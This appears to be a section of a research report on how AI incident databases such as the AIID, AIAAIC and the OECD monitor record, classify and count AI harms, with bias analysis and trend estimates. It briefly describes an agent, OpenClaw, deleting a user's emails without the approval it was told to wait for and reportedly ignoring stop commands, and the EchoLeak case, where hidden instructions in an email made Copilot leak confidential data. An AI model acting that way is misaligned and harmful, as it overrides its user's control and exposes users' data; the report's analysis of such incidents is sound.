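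News outlets in different countries also emphasise different risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find the negative effects of AI described in 31,252 English-language articles and sort them into risk categories. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall, but their share was much smaller in Indian and Israeli outlets than in outlets from the other four countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks.

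The sample leaves out most paywalled articles and includes general discussion of risks as well as specific incidents. It still shows that the choice of newspapers can affect which risks look most important. A provider that compiles its list of risks from press-based records partly adopts the priorities of news editors.

### Language and country

Agarwal and Nene measured the geographical imbalance in AIAAIC in May 2024, when 424 of its 905 incidents (46.9%) listed only the United States as their country. The United Kingdom had 59, China 53 and India 21. India had about a twentieth as many records as the United States, despite having about four times the population.

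These figures do not separate differences in reporting from differences in exposure to AI. American companies make and use a great deal of AI, so the United States would have many incidents even if reporting were equally good everywhere. AIAAIC's country field can also refer to where a system comes from, not just where it did harm.

The AIID had no country field, but Agarwal and Nene counted its reports by news outlet. The Guardian supplied the most, with 143, followed by The Verge, The New York Times, The Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC. All eight publish mainly in English. Richards and colleagues describe the AIID's reports as almost exclusively in English.

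Stronger evidence of missing incidents comes from Atherton's searches in south-eastern Europe. The batch of 109 new records from February to April 2026 includes 12 from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, most of them about fake medical advertisements or political manipulation. Eight of the 12 date from 2023 or 2024. Local-language reports of these events already existed, so the events had passed every filter up to disclosure, and the AIID missed them at capture. This kind of loss is probably the easiest to fix, because the reports are public and an editor only has to look for them.

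### Well-known companies and unknown developers

Richards and colleagues checked the AIID against a list of 16 prominent technology companies and platforms, including Google, Meta, Tesla, OpenAI and Baidu. At least one of them had developed or deployed the AI system in 35% of incidents. In Agarwal and Nene's earlier count, Tesla was the most frequent deployer with 39 incidents, ahead of Facebook with 36 and Google with 28.

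*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies tell investors about AI risks, warns that press-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Incidents involving well-known companies are more newsworthy, but large companies also have more users. Booth (2026), in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, calls their prominence unsurprising given their market dominance. Nobody can say how much of the 35% comes from press attention without knowing how much people used each company's products.

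Many incident records do not identify the AI developer, which is a serious problem for a provider that wants to learn about its own model. According to Booth, more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton told TIME that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, the reports implicate Meta but do not mention the tools the scammers used. Richards and colleagues found that in 9.4% of all incidents neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and that four-fifths of these cases involved deepfakes.

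### Sudden and slow harm

Unlike a car crash, a gradual loss of income or mental health usually has no date, place or police report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC's definition also requires it to be sudden. These databases are therefore unlikely to include harms that build up without one triggering event. For example, they may include a copyright violation by an image generator, but not the slow fall in the value of human artists' work that many such violations could cause.

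Simon Mylius, who works on MIT's incident tracker, told TIME that a single case involving privacy, the erosion of rights or misinformation may look minor, but many such cases can add up to significant harm. In research on children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) names emotional dependence and subtle persuasion as harms that rarely produce a reportable event.

This bias matters for systemic risk because the Code's list of risk types includes damage to public mental health. Millions of people could become slightly more dependent on a chatbot without any single case being newsworthy.

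### Who brings incidents to light

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined how incidents became public. It analysed the 202 AIAAIC entries from 2023 and 2024 that had a privacy or ethics label and passed screening. Two researchers coded each case and settled disagreements in weekly meetings. Some incidents had more than one source of disclosure, so the numbers below add up to more than 202.

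| Source of disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| News media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts and regulators | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| AI developers | 6 | 3% |
| Organisations that use the AI system | 4 | 2% |
| Organisations that hold large datasets | 3 | 1% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
| White-hat hackers | 2 | 1% |
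| Not stated | 14 | 7% |

Victims and other members of the public were the largest group reporting incidents, so harms may go unrecorded when the people affected do not know that an AI system was responsible or have nobody to tell. Mengesha and colleagues expect harm to marginalised or remote populations to be among the least likely to reach a database.

The records do include vulnerable people. Richards and colleagues found harm to them in 34% of AIID incidents, and AIAAIC has an entry on an Indian identity scheme whose algorithm declared living people dead. Older people lost their pensions because of such errors. But cases usually get recorded only if someone who can reach the public takes them up. The pupils in New Jersey had parents who organised meetings, and one of the girls met lawmakers in Washington. Victims without such support are much less likely to appear, and even records about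 children rely on accounts from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms.

Companies rarely report their own incidents. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* found developers or their partners responsible in 67 of the 202 incidents, but developers had disclosed only six. The study suggests that developers may fear for their reputation, be unaware of privacy and ethical risks, or underestimate the value of openness. These explanations are reasonable, but they are guesses because the study did not include interviews with the companies.

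The sample probably exaggerates companies' silence somewhat, because AIAAIC collects public controversies and a company's routine notice about a fault may never become one. The sample also missed relevant cases. The researchers checked 20 random entries without a privacy or ethics label and found that 12 fitted their definitions, although these cases showed similar patterns.

In 2023 the AIID's editors began to label official responses from the companies behind incidents, hoping to learn what had gone wrong technically. Richards and colleagues analysed the whole database as of March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Only 163 reports, relating to 48 incidents, had the label. Most of these were reactions from victims, politicians and other outsiders, or quotes that journalists had obtained from a company. Only five were official responses of the kind the editors wanted, such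 as Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages. Even these five lacked the technical detail that other developers would need to avoid the same mistake.

The missing information is especially important for models still under development. A developer may see a dangerous failure in an internal test months before release, when no customer or journalist could notice it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* therefore describes incidents before deployment as a blind spot.

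Companies have less reason to keep quiet about an incident when someone else is at fault. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's capabilities, and the AIID recorded the incident. Records based on company announcements may therefore overrepresent misuse by outsiders relative to the company's own failures.

### Confidentiality and national security

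Some incidents are known to the authorities but not to the public. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security reasons. They offer no figures, and outsiders have no obvious way to produce any. The resulting bias in the databases could still be large for biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, where a detailed public account might help the next attacker.

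Mandatory reporting does not necessarily bring incidents into public databases. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report certain serious incidents to authorities, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. A serious incident at one company could therefore be on file at the AI Office but missing from the public databases, and a competitor would learn of it only if the company, the AI Office or a journalist made it known.

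### The case for press-based records

Atherton accepts that the AIID is incomplete. He told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents, that contributors submit only some of the coverage, and that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. He still considers news one of the best public sources available for now.

The disclosure figures support him. If developers reveal only 3% of incidents, a database that relied on voluntary company reports would probably be much smaller. Allaham and colleagues add that journalists are independent of the companies and can uncover effects that conflict with corporate goals. Investigative reporters helped expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and problems with COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts used to predict reoffending.

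A second defence is that a biased record can still provide a lower bound. If a database documents six deaths, the true number is at least six, however many others went unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues think underreporting is so widespread that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable minimum for most harms.

Incident counts give a reliable minimum for the number of people harmed only if the analyst checks the records first. AIM's 77 matches for self-harm in 2025 came down to three individual cases, so 77 would be a false minimum. Using software, the researchers estimated that the matching AIID records for that year covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of that total came from two composite records, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed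 to promote harm. Neither record documents thousands of individual cases. To get a reliable minimum, an analyst has to remove duplicates, confirm that AI played a part, and count the same thing throughout, whether deaths, victims or conversations.

A minimum count is most useful for harms where even a few cases are unacceptable. For example, if a provider finds three well-documented deaths and considers that too many, it can act without knowing how many more there were.

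## How incidents are defined and classified

These databases hold too many records for anyone to read them all, so a search for systemic risks depends on how the records are labelled. The databases and EU law define an incident differently, so the same event can be an incident under one definition, a hazard under another and neither under a third. As of July 2025 there was no consensus definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

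### Four definitions

Atherton and McGregor define an incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as an event in which an AI system played a part in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. An allegation is enough because the AIID does not resolve disputed facts.

The OECD's definition requires actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four types of harm:

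- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD also has more serious categories, up to the "AI disaster", which disrupts a community or society and may leave it unable to cope using its own resources.

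The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" (Article 3(49), quoted in draft guidelines by the European Commission, 2025) covers similar types of harm but sets a higher threshold for most of them. However, its clause on fundamental rights, read literally, makes even a minor breach of the relevant EU laws a serious incident, whereas the OECD's own "serious incident" requires a serious violation.

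The draft guidelines explain some of these terms. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, impairment of a bodily function, and conditions that require a hospital stay. But the guidelines cover high-risk AI systems. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that they do not address the separate duty of general-purpose model providers under Article 55, so these providers can use the thresholds only by analogy.

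A near miss under the Code is narrower than the AIID's near harm or the OECD's hazard, because it covers only cases where people avoided a serious incident. The table applies the four definitions to seven events, assuming for the Code that each event involved a general-purpose model.

| Event | AIID | OECD | AI Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient dies because of an AI system's error | Incident | Serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
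| A worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously | Incident | Hazard | None | Near miss, if it could have seriously injured someone |
| The robot detects its own fault and shuts down | Usually none | Arguably a hazard | None | Arguably a near miss |
| A bank clerk stops a €500 transfer to a scammer with a cloned voice | Incident | Hazard | None | Probably none |
| A chatbot reinforces a user's delusions, and the user is distressed but needs no treatment | Incident | Incident | Probably none | Depends on how bad it could have become |
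| A developer trains a model on copyrighted books without permission | Usually none | Incident | Depends on the reading of the rights clause | Depends on the same reading |
| A paper demonstrates a theoretical attack on a type of model | Issue | Hazard | None | None |

The two databases treat near harm differently, which makes their incident counts hard to compare. The AIID usually excludes the robot that shuts itself down, but analysts need cases in which safeguards succeeded to judge how well they work.

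### Near misses and predictions among the OECD's hazards

The OECD's hazard category, as Perset and Aranda describe it, explicitly includes near misses and also covers "AI-related risks" that could lead to incidents. These are very different, because a near miss has already happened, while a risk may be only a forecast.

A run of 16 records from 30 April to 2 May 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) contains five hazards, none of which is a near miss:

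- The US Navy hired Domino Data Lab, for nearly $100 million, to develop AI that detects underwater mines in the Strait of Hormuz.
- The US Department of Defense signed agreements with seven technology companies to use their AI in secret military operations.
- US officials considered cutting the deadline for fixing critical software flaws from two weeks to three days, because AI helps hackers to exploit them faster.
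- The Turkish company Baykar unveiled an autonomous munition with a range of more than 1,000 km.
- A record on the US military's use of AI mentions both mine detection and a targeting error that reportedly killed more than 160 civilians in Iran.

In the first four cases, nothing had gone wrong. The mine-detection system is meant to prevent harm, and according to the software's own explanation for the label, it could plausibly lead to "preventing or managing harm". The fifth record, by contrast, reports deaths and should be an incident, but its explanation covers only the mine-detection contract. This mismatch may arise because AIM's software bases the label and the summary on different sets of articles.

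In the same run, the software also labelled it an incident when AI cameras in Arizona and Colorado spotted wildfires early. Nobody was harmed, but the software applied the label because AI had "directly prevented harm". The newer category for beneficial use may since have reduced such errors.

Sixteen records are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that hazards are often predictions. Other hazards are real near misses, such as the case of the Argentine teenager whose possible school attack the police prevented. A provider looking for near misses therefore has to read each hazard and check whether events were already leading towards serious harm and what stopped them. The predictions can still suggest risks to list, though a provider would learn more from the experts or officials who made them than from a machine-written summary.

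### The main classification schemes

A taxonomy sorts incident records by features such as the type of harm or its cause. Two of the AIID's taxonomies, the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy and Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), are older than the OECD's definitions. The CSET taxonomy describes the harm, the AI system, the people and organisations involved, and the circumstances. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. GMF is for technical analysis and records the system's purpose, the technology it used and why it failed.

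According to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the CSET scheme has 70 criteria and GMF has 18. Labelling incidents in such detail takes a lot of work, and by 2024 only 214 of the AIID's more than 750 incidents had CSET labels. Paeth and colleagues describe the scheme as an illustration of what is possible.

MIT's taxonomies have fewer categories. The causal taxonomy covers whether a human, an AI or something else caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks into 24 subdomains within seven domains, such as discrimination or malicious use.

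The OECD's common reporting framework is both a form for submitting incidents and a scheme for classifying them. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AIID and AIM. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The system's name, its version, and the date are optional.

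### Who applies the labels, and how far they agree

Two CSET annotators independently classify each AIID incident that receives CSET labels, and their classifications then undergo peer review and random quality checks, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, like AIM, uses language models to classify incidents instead. It applies MIT's taxonomies and others to the AIID's reports. The tracker covered about 1,600 incidents when MIT's *How is AI harming us?* described it. The company Arcola AI runs the software, which began as a proof of concept, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*.

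The tracker's June 2026 pilot measured how closely labellers agree. MIT chose 10 incidents, and two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified each one, using only the reports in the database. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on labels, which MIT compared with those from eight language models.

For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, MIT used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

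κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that one rater puts at level i and the other at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two ratings were unrelated. The weight w makes a two-level disagreement count four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Agreement between the two reviewers was only 0.31 on the severity of harm ("fair" on the usual scale) and 0.56 ("moderate") on the AI Act's risk levels, which run from minimal to unacceptable. Incomplete reports probably explain part of the disagreement, as do categories that require judgment about law and causes.

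Several language models matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on severity, causes and domains. The models did much worse on the AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After MIT made the instructions clearer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five taxonomies. It gave the same answer in repeated runs 94% of the time on average.

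These results support using language models for a first sort, but they don't show that the labels are accurate. Two experts reach only 0.31 on severity, so matching them is a low standard. The comparison also favours the models, because a consensus label should contain fewer mistakes than one person's first answer and so be easier to agree with. MIT also tested the clearer instructions on the same 10 incidents it used to develop them. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

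### What the MIT tracker shows

The tracker's largest domain is malicious actors, followed by AI system safety, failures and limitations. Most incidents in the malicious actors domain are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is generating deepfake videos. According to MIT, about half of all incidents had an intentional cause, 5% fell into the AI Act's "unacceptable" level and 26% fell into its "high risk" level.

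The Act's risk levels apply to uses of AI, whereas systemic risk concerns the capabilities and effects of general-purpose models. A biased recruitment tool can be high-risk without posing systemic risk, and a frontier model that helps a hacker may not fit any of the levels well. The 5% and 26% figures therefore don't measure what share of incidents involve systemic risk.

Only 2% of incidents arose before deployment. The AI Incident Database (AIID) leaves out most of what goes wrong before release because of its public sources and its rule on test failures, so the low figure is not evidence that development is safe.

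### Searching for harm to workers

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested whether labels help a researcher find one risk. AIM has a label for affected "workers". It returned 600 incidents when filtered to the United States and to January 2023 through 1 August 2024.

The AIID had no label for incidents concerning AI's effects on workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their reports for words such as "hiring", "workplace" and "unemployment". The search matched about 126 incidents, and after reading their reports, Ledford judged that 57 concerned such effects.

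The individual keywords worked poorly. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but they made up only about a tenth of the 57. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, but only 11 were relevant because the word often referred to payments to consumers. The search may also have missed relevant incidents whose reports used none of the keywords.

The counts of 600 for AIM and 57 for Ledford's AIID set are not directly comparable as numbers of harms. AIM marked 35% of its records as future threats, which leaves about 390, while Ledford excluded speculative harms. AIM's label also covers both people who build AI systems and people whose jobs AI changes. On the other hand, the AIID search was not limited to recent American cases.

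Ledford concluded that neither database presents labour risks in enough detail, or reliably enough, to support comprehensive policy. Searches for systemic risks can have the same problem. If a database has no label for a risk, the results depend on which keywords the researcher chooses, and researchers still have to read the records when a label is very broad.

### One incident under every scheme

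In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that an AI agent had started deleting her emails. The agent, OpenClaw, is open-source software that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a user's accounts. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved.

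The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the failure to context compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's working memory. Yue said her instruction was lost in this step. The agent reportedly ignored repeated commands to stop, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to end the program.

Accounts of the damage differ. The AIID describes an attempt to delete emails, TechBriefly reports more than 200 deletions, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) mentions hundreds. The first two rows of the table show the databases' own labels, and the other rows show the result of applying each scheme to the public facts.

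| Scheme | Classification | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident, in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse | Harm or near harm? |
| AIM | Incident, economic or property harm to workers and business | Was this a harm to workers? |
| OECD common framework | Direct cause, incident, economic or property harm | Version unknown |
| CSET | Harm has occurred, if emails were lost | Is lost data tangible harm? |
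| GMF | Goal: managing email. Method: language-model agent. Failure: lost instruction | The cause rests on Yue's account |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment | The agent meant to delete the emails, but Yue did not |
| MIT domain taxonomy | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Poor reliability, or goals in conflict with the user's? |
| AI Act | Not a serious incident | None, on the reported damage |
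| The Code | Not a near miss | None, for a single inbox |

Because AIM labels this record "workers", a search like Ledford's could return it, although no one's job was at stake. The AIID's grouping, which Atherton describes as editorial, puts the case alongside ransomware attacks and a trick that made a trading bot hand over $200,000. An analyst interested in agents that act against their users' wishes would have to separate the accidents from the crimes by hand.

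Appendix 1.3 of the Code also lists sources of systemic risk, grouped into a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave), and the conditions of its use. Incident 1542 involved all three. The agent could act autonomously and use tools, it did not follow its user's intent, and it had access to an inbox and little effective human oversight.

Loss of control is the closest of the four specified risks, because Yue could not direct the agent from her phone. But she could still shut it down, and the damage was limited to one inbox. The incident would be more informative as a precursor, a less harmful event that shares a causal mechanism with a feared catastrophe. Whether it is one depends on whether the stop commands reached the model, which the public record does not show. If they never did, the cause was probably an ordinary software fault. If the model received them and carried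 on, the case is much closer to the loss of control that the Code describes.

### What analysts need and rarely find

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a method for working out why incidents involving AI agents happen. The method is modelled on accident investigation in fields such as aviation and covers three types of cause. System factors come from development, such as training data or faults in the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task or too much access to tools. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think like people.

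To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, documentation of the system, and details of its tools. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AIID and AIM do not contain these items, because both rely on public information. For a systemic-risk analyst, four gaps are especially important, and Incident 1542 has all of them:

- Model version: the record names OpenClaw but not the language model behind it. No model provider can tell from the record whether the incident involved its own model, or whether a newer version would behave differently.
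- Safeguards: Yue told the agent to wait for approval. It is unclear whether any software enforced this, or whether the instruction was only text that the model could lose.
- Tool access: the agent could evidently act on the inbox, but the record does not list its permissions or explain why the commands from Yue's phone failed.
- What the model added: a badly written email filter can also delete hundreds of messages. To link the harm to high-impact capabilities, an analyst has to know what the model contributed beyond ordinary software.

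Even technical disclosures can leave such gaps. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could identify the general causes from public advisories, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway, which would call for a different remedy.

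Some of this evidence is also deleted quickly. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The AIID created Incident 1542 almost four months after the event. By then, a provider with a 30-day limit would normally have deleted its logs, although Yue may still have had some on her own computer.

### A common form with several taxonomies

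Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a reporting format early, because aligning separate systems later would be costly. With a common format, regulators could compare cases across countries and find duplicates more easily. The OECD plans to accept public submissions to AIM in this format and to label news-based records with the same criteria.

There are also good reasons to keep several taxonomies. A lawyer may want to know which right an AI system violated, while an engineer needs to know the technical cause, and a single scheme that served both would be long and slow to fill in. Broad categories can hide important differences. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from the AIID's editors in which the same type of self-driving car crashes twice, once because another vehicle brakes unexpectedly and once because the car misreads a stop sign. A taxonomy may give both crashes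 the same labels, although they need different fixes.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts more than one taxonomy. A test version of its *Taxonomy Policy* gives preference to taxonomies that researchers have already applied to incidents and that, ideally, can be translated into other major taxonomies. MIT's tracker applies five taxonomies to the same reports, which shows that using several is practical.

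It is probably best to record a common set of facts about each incident and classify them under several taxonomies. Researchers can relabel old records whenever a better scheme or model appears, but they often cannot recover a model version or a log that nobody kept. The OECD framework therefore has its priorities reversed for systemic risk. It requires a judgment of severity, on which MIT's two reviewers often disagreed, but leaves the system's name and version optional. Leaving them optional makes sense for a public form, because a victim may not know which model was involved. Developers usually know, and the framework allows authorities to make more fields mandatory in their own forms.

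## What incident counts say about frequency and trend

The number of recorded incidents is growing. The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Booth reports that the count grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which makes the 2025 figure about three and a half times that of 2022. AIM added about 330 records a month in 2025 and reached 435 a month at the start of 2026, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

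### Three factors behind every count

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes at least three things. They can be written as a product:

expected records = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with chatbots in a year, 10 in every million lead to harm, and 20% of the harmful ones end up in a database. The expected number of records is 20. The table shows four hypothetical ways this number could rise to 60.

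| What changed | Conversations | Harms per million | Reporting probability | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first year) | 10 million | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| People used chatbots more | 30 million | 10 | 20% | 60 |
| Chatbots became more dangerous | 10 million | 30 | 20% | 60 |
| The press covered more cases | 10 million | 10 | 60% | 60 |
| Use grew sixfold and chatbots became safer | 60 million | 5 | 20% | 60 |

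The count triples in all four cases, although the danger per conversation triples in one and halves in another.

Even a real rise in harm per use may not come from the model. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure causes harm. In its invented example, a bank's AI system handles 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3% of them. If the bank acts on nearly every output automatically, 85% of the failures cause harm, or about 25 a month. If staff review the larger loans, only 15% do, or four to five a month. If staff stopped reviewing those loans, incidents could rise more than fivefold with no change to the model. A provider looking for risks that come from a model's capabilities would have to rule out such a change in automation, but the AIID has no field for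 the level of automation.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

To account for growth in AI news overall, the OECD divides its count of incidents and hazards by the number of all AI-related news events. On AIM's main page, the OECD states that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". In a January 2026 conference talk, the OECD (2026) described the share as stable. Either way, AI news overall has grown at least as fast as news about AI's harms.

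Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news helps correct for a general rise in press interest, but it does not measure exposure to AI systems. AI news also covers product launches, investments and politics, so if newspapers double their coverage of data centres, incidents make up a smaller share of AI news even though the risk of harm has not changed.

Press interest can also raise the number of records directly, even when risk has not increased, because AIM's hazards include warnings. A run of 17 records from 12 to 14 September 2026 contains eight warnings, four of which came from that month's American debate about the dangers of advanced AI.

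The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also compares its 14 themes, which include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, by their share of coverage. The shares add up to 100%, so one theme's share can rise only if another's falls. If privacy fell from 20% to 10% of coverage while the total tripled, it would count as a declining theme even though the number of privacy records had risen by half.

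Counts by type of harm avoid this problem, and they move in different directions. Booth found that AIID reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. These figures still combine all three factors. Fewer reports of discrimination could mean that systems became fairer or that journalists shifted their attention to chatbots and deepfakes.

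### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors for one harm. Their unit of exposure was a conversation in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations a chatbot encouraged the thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025, starting with the two databases.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
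|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching records | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| AIM: matching records | 8 | 77 |
| AIM: individual cases | 1 | 3 |

From 2024 to 2025, matching records grew sixfold in the AIID and almost tenfold in AIM. Without duplicates, safety tests and composite stories, the increase is threefold in both. This agreement is weaker evidence of a trend than it may seem, because only eight AIID cases remain. If they had fallen into the two years at random, six or more would have been in 2025 about one time in seven. The researchers' search software is supposed to omit the trend if either year has fewer than three matches, and the AIID had only two for 2024.

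They therefore used the databases only as a minimum and estimated the totals from other sources, in three steps:

1. Users: ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. From the American share of these users (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, the researchers estimated that the weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million to 243 million.
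2. Exposure: OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users, applied to every month and every chatbot, gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. Harm: based on OpenAI's tests, they assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

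The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. Someone who saw only the raw counts would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

The estimate depends on several simplifications. It treats users of all chatbots alike, regardless of age, and assumes they used the default model. A person with several conversations in a week counts once, while a conversation that lasts several weeks counts more than once. The researchers also had to use linear interpolation to fill gaps between published user figures.

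The estimate depends far more on applying OpenAI's test results to all chatbots than on any other assumption. The number of harmful conversations is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by the share of undesirable responses, so dividing by exposure returns that share. The fall to 0.56 therefore reflects a weighted average of OpenAI's test results, and the user figures affect only how much weight each month gets. If other companies' chatbots had kept giving undesirable responses 60% of the time, and ChatGPT had about two-thirds of the use, harm per conversation would have fallen only to about 0.7 of its 2024 level.

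Comparing whole years also hides changes within 2025. In January 2024, there were 34 million weekly users and the rate of undesirable responses was 60%. In December 2025, there were 243 million and the rate was 8%. Users had increased about sevenfold and the rate had fallen by a slightly larger factor, so the weekly number of harmful conversations was about the same in both months. On these assumptions, that number peaked in July 2025 and then fell by roughly four-fifths. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method represents a spike and reversal as a steady change.

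They rate their confidence as medium and also express it in numbers. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, as 95% intervals. A simulation then drew many random values for all four estimates and calculated the change in harm per exposure each time:

change = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

H is harm, E is exposure, and 1 and 2 are the two years. A negative result means that harm per exposure fell. The method treats changes within 0.05 of zero as flat and gives extra weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction is uncertain. It assigned 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating, where escalating means that both exposure and harm per exposure rose.

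These percentages summarise the researchers' judgment and are not measured probabilities. The error factors are rough guesses. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate is a multiple of the exposure estimate, so an error in the number of users would affect both. A much bigger uncertainty is whether OpenAI's tests represent real conversations.

### Better and worse measures of exposure

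The same method gives a firmer answer for driverless cars, because US companies must report certain crashes and also publish some mileage figures. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, for which Mengesha and colleagues averaged two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone gives a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, still below the 2024 rate. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

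For wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match, the trend depends on whether the analyst counts records or people harmed. The AIID had six records of such arrests for both 2022 and 2024, but the estimated number of people harmed in them rose from six to between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union lists two cases for each of those years. How often local police use the technology is largely unknown, and the researchers declined to classify the trend.

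Attackers do not publish how often they attempt AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake investment scams, and failed attempts often go unreported. The same problem applies to cyber offence and harmful manipulation, two of the four specified risks in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A provider can count known attacks, but it usually lacks the number of attempts it would need to turn that count into a rate.

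### An insurance index of incidents and usage

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure for frontier AI as a whole that would be equivalent to road deaths per mile driven. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the lead author's employer, which has a commercial interest in AI being insurable.

Their incident index is the average of four series, each measured relative to 2023 where data exist:

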